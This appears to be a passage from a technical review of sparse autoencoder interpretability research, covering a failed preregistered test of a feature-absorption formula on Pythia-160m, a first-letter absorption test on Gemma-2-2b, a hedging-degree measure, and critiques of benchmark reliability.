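The formula predicted the transition to within about 5% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues checked. The check computed the same two costs for random inputs and counted how often the parent's was lower, so it did not test training. The trained SAEs are better evidence. In 12 of 16 settings, TopK SAEs switched from child latents to a parent latent within one step of the predicted k. In the other four, which had families of 16, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's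 distinct parts.

The boundary compares only two strategies, as stated in the paper, and others can have lower loss even in small cases. With two active children and α² = 0.25, using only the parent's latent leaves a squared error of 0.50, while using only one child's latent, with its activation raised to 1.8, leaves 0.45. In the two-child case, the child's latent leaves less error at every value of α, so the parent's latent is never the best single latent. The formula therefore gives the point where two codes have equal loss, but the best dictionary may change at a different point.

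### The preregistered test on Pythia-160m

Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test of the prediction on a language model, including the criterion for success. They used 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and a public TopK SAE with 32,768 latents. For each family, they estimated α² from the model's activations and computed the boundary, using the family's size K in place of the number of active children. They then recorded how often a word's strongest latent was the one most common among the family's words.

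A higher boundary should make the autoencoder less likely to learn a shared latent, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between the boundary and shared latents. A correlation of −0.6 or lower would have counted as a success and anything above −0.3 as a failure. The measured correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Results from other layers and a larger model did not support the prediction either.

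| Model and location | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 3 | +0.34 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 (preregistered) | +0.41 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 9 | +0.42 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 11 | −0.35 |
| Pythia-160m, feed-forward block of layer 6 | +0.12 |
| Pythia-410m, feed-forward block of layer 12 | +0.49 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the positive correlations mainly to the measure. In a family of K words, any latent can have a share of about 1/K by chance, so small families seem to share latents more. The formula for the boundary also contains K, and when they subtracted the 1/K baseline, the correlations at layer 6 fell to near zero. This explains the positive sign but leaves no evidence of the predicted effect. The explanation is also doubtful for Pythia-410m, where the paper reports both that controlling for K changed the correlation by at most 0.05 and that it removed the signal. Both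 can't be true of a correlation of 0.49.

After this failure, they developed a second measure, which takes the similarity of a family's parent direction to the SAE's decoder columns and subtracts the average similarity for its children. On new families, this measure correlated with the boundary at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, and groups of unrelated words did not reproduce the correlations. Because they fixed the measure before scoring the new families, the correlations are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of measure. But the measure and the boundary come from the same activations. If a family's words lie close to a common direction in the model, α² is small and the parent direction is prominent, which could produce a negative correlation regardless of the SAE's objective. Word frequency could also matter, since the unrelated groups were not matched for it.

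They rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the families' most common latents had a median cosine of 0.94. However, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in about the same way, so the cosine should be high with or without it.

### Measures that need no true features

The synthetic benchmark can also show whether the usual scores for language-model SAEs are trustworthy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and compared their scores on synthetic versions of the tests with how well they had recovered the planted features. Chanin also repeated the real tests on language-model SAEs.

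Two tests that measure how well switching off latents removes a concept did badly in the audit. One gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. The other's scores were negatively correlated with recovery of the planted features when it switched off many latents. These two tests disagreed about reweighted Matryoshka SAEs in the previous section, so neither of those earlier results is good evidence for or against that remedy. The gains in detecting concepts with few latents are better supported, since the main problem the audit found with that kind of test is noise.

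Noise matters most when the SAEs are similar. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. The audit leaves out absorption scores because they measure one failure rather than overall quality.

### The first-letter test for absorption

To measure absorption in a language model, one needs a hierarchy that is known in advance. Spelling provides one, because the word "short" always starts with S. If a model has a feature for "short" and another for "starts with S", the first is a child of the second. Chanin and colleagues built their test in *A is for Absorption* on this fact:

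1. Give the model a prompt with several words and their first letters, ending with a new word, and record the activations at that word.
2. For each letter, train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the activations whether the word starts with that letter.
3. Find the main latents for the letter. There can be several, since an SAE may use one latent for "l" and another for "L". A further latent counts if adding it to a small classifier raises F1 by more than 0.03.
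4. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
5. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect beats the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

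The word "short" is an example of what the test detects. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, the main S latent did not fire on this word, and a latent for the word itself fired instead. That latent's cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling, and the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent.

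They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, and L1 SAEs on two other models. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend for ReLU and TopK SAEs. In Gemma Scope, letter latents had high precision and low recall in sparser SAEs, and low precision and high recall in denser ones, as on the synthetic benchmark.

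The ablation in the last step is essential because the cosine threshold excludes little. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, about one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. But ablation limits the test to the first 17 or so layers, because after that the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version without ablation on GPT-2. In this version, full absorption requires every main latent to be off and another latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. It does not test whether the model uses that component.

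Even with ablation, a high absorption rate may not come from the mechanism in the four-feature experiment. If L0 is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features into its latents and leaves some latents inactive, so a word's latent may gain part of the letter direction while the letter's latent stays off. This would also explain the trends, because wider SAEs need a higher L0, and widening one at a fixed L0 makes the shortage worse. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether the letter latent's encoder has a negative weight on the word's direction, as absorption predicts.

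Alternatively, the language model itself may store "short" in a direction that already contains some of "starts with S", and an SAE that learned this direction would be describing the model correctly. The ablation shows that the S component affects the output, but not that the SAE put it into the latent. Dorrell found no strict hierarchies among a GPT-2 SAE's latents, which fits absorption equally well but has the same limitation.

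A low absorption rate can also be misleading. The original test misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction, so the paper that introduced it considers the rate an underestimate. The newer version adds a score for partial absorption, which counts contributions from other latents when the main ones supply too little. Hedging could also lower the rate, because a parent's latent is more likely to fire with the child if its encoder contains some of the child. This may explain part of the low absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, and the test would count it as an improvement.

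### Hedging degree

Looking for hedging doesn't require a known hierarchy. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues measure it using the contrast drawn earlier. Giving a missing feature its own latent should remove the hedged parts of that feature from the old decoder columns, whereas under absorption those columns don't change.

They start with a trained SAE of L latents and make a copy with N = 64 additional latents. Both versions then train further on the same text. For each original latent i, they subtract its decoder column in the unextended version from the one in the extended version, with all columns at length 1:

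δᵢ = wᵢ(extended) − wᵢ(unextended)

Training the unextended version for just as long removes changes that would have happened anyway. They then measure how much of δᵢ lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder columns, subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions, and average over the latents:

h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

Here P_new and P_rand are the projections onto the two spaces. A positive hedging degree h means that the old latents changed more along the new latents than along random directions.

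On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest Chanin and colleagues tested. L0 had a minor effect compared with width. Over values from about 5 to 200, the hedging degree rose only in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0. Layer also made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs had higher values than L1 SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues suggest this may be because the L1 penalty reduces hedging between positively correlated features.

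The trend with width is the one expected from hedging, but the measure would probably produce it anyway. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new latent removed its feature from ten old ones, at most 640 latents in the widest SAE would change, or about 1%, and the average over all latents would be tiny however badly those 640 had been mixed. The researchers tested other values of N only at a width of 8,192, where h kept rising until N reached about 250. Making N a fixed fraction of the width would give a fairer comparison.

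A value above zero is also weaker evidence of hedging than it seems. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any changes to the old ones are likely to lie mostly along the high-variance directions. The new latents and these changes could therefore overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging. Columns from a separately trained SAE would be a better control. Feature splitting could also produce a positive value. If a new latent takes over part of what an old latent represented, the old latent's decoder column may move away from the new latent's, even though the old latent contained no separate missing feature.

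The comparison between BatchTopK and L1 SAEs has a simpler problem, which is that they were trained at different learning rates, 0.0003 for BatchTopK and 0.00007 for L1. Since h depends on how far the latents move, a learning rate about four times as high could raise h by itself. L0 also differed, at 25 for BatchTopK and about 50 for L1.

### One added latent

Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, again on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. After another 250 million tokens of training, the new latent fired on HTML references to CSS files, the style sheets that control a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page and often marks it as a style sheet.

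The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy in which links to CSS files are one kind of link that uses "rel". It is a plausible example of hedging, and more informative than the average because it shows which features were involved. But they chose the latent with the largest loss out of 8,192, and some latent would have the largest loss even if the changes were noise. The related meanings of the old and new latents make noise less likely, though splitting could produce the same result if the old latent had represented both the attribute and the CSS files it often links to. A stronger test would be to use firing patterns to predict which old latents should lose part of the new direction, then compare those predictions with the whole ranking.

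### Clusters of latents that fire together

In earlier work, Clarke and colleagues (2024) reported that some latents in language-model SAEs form clusters whose members fire together more often than chance would predict, and that some of these clusters are easier to interpret as a group than one latent at a time.

Such clusters show that the latents are not independent, but not that any latent is merged. An SAE that perfectly recovered a set of correlated features would have latents with the same correlations. Clusters could also appear if an SAE with too high an L0 divided one feature among several latents, or if the model represented something continuous, such as a quantity, that needs several latents to cover its range. Full absorption would remove a parent and child from the clusters, because their latents would no longer fire together.
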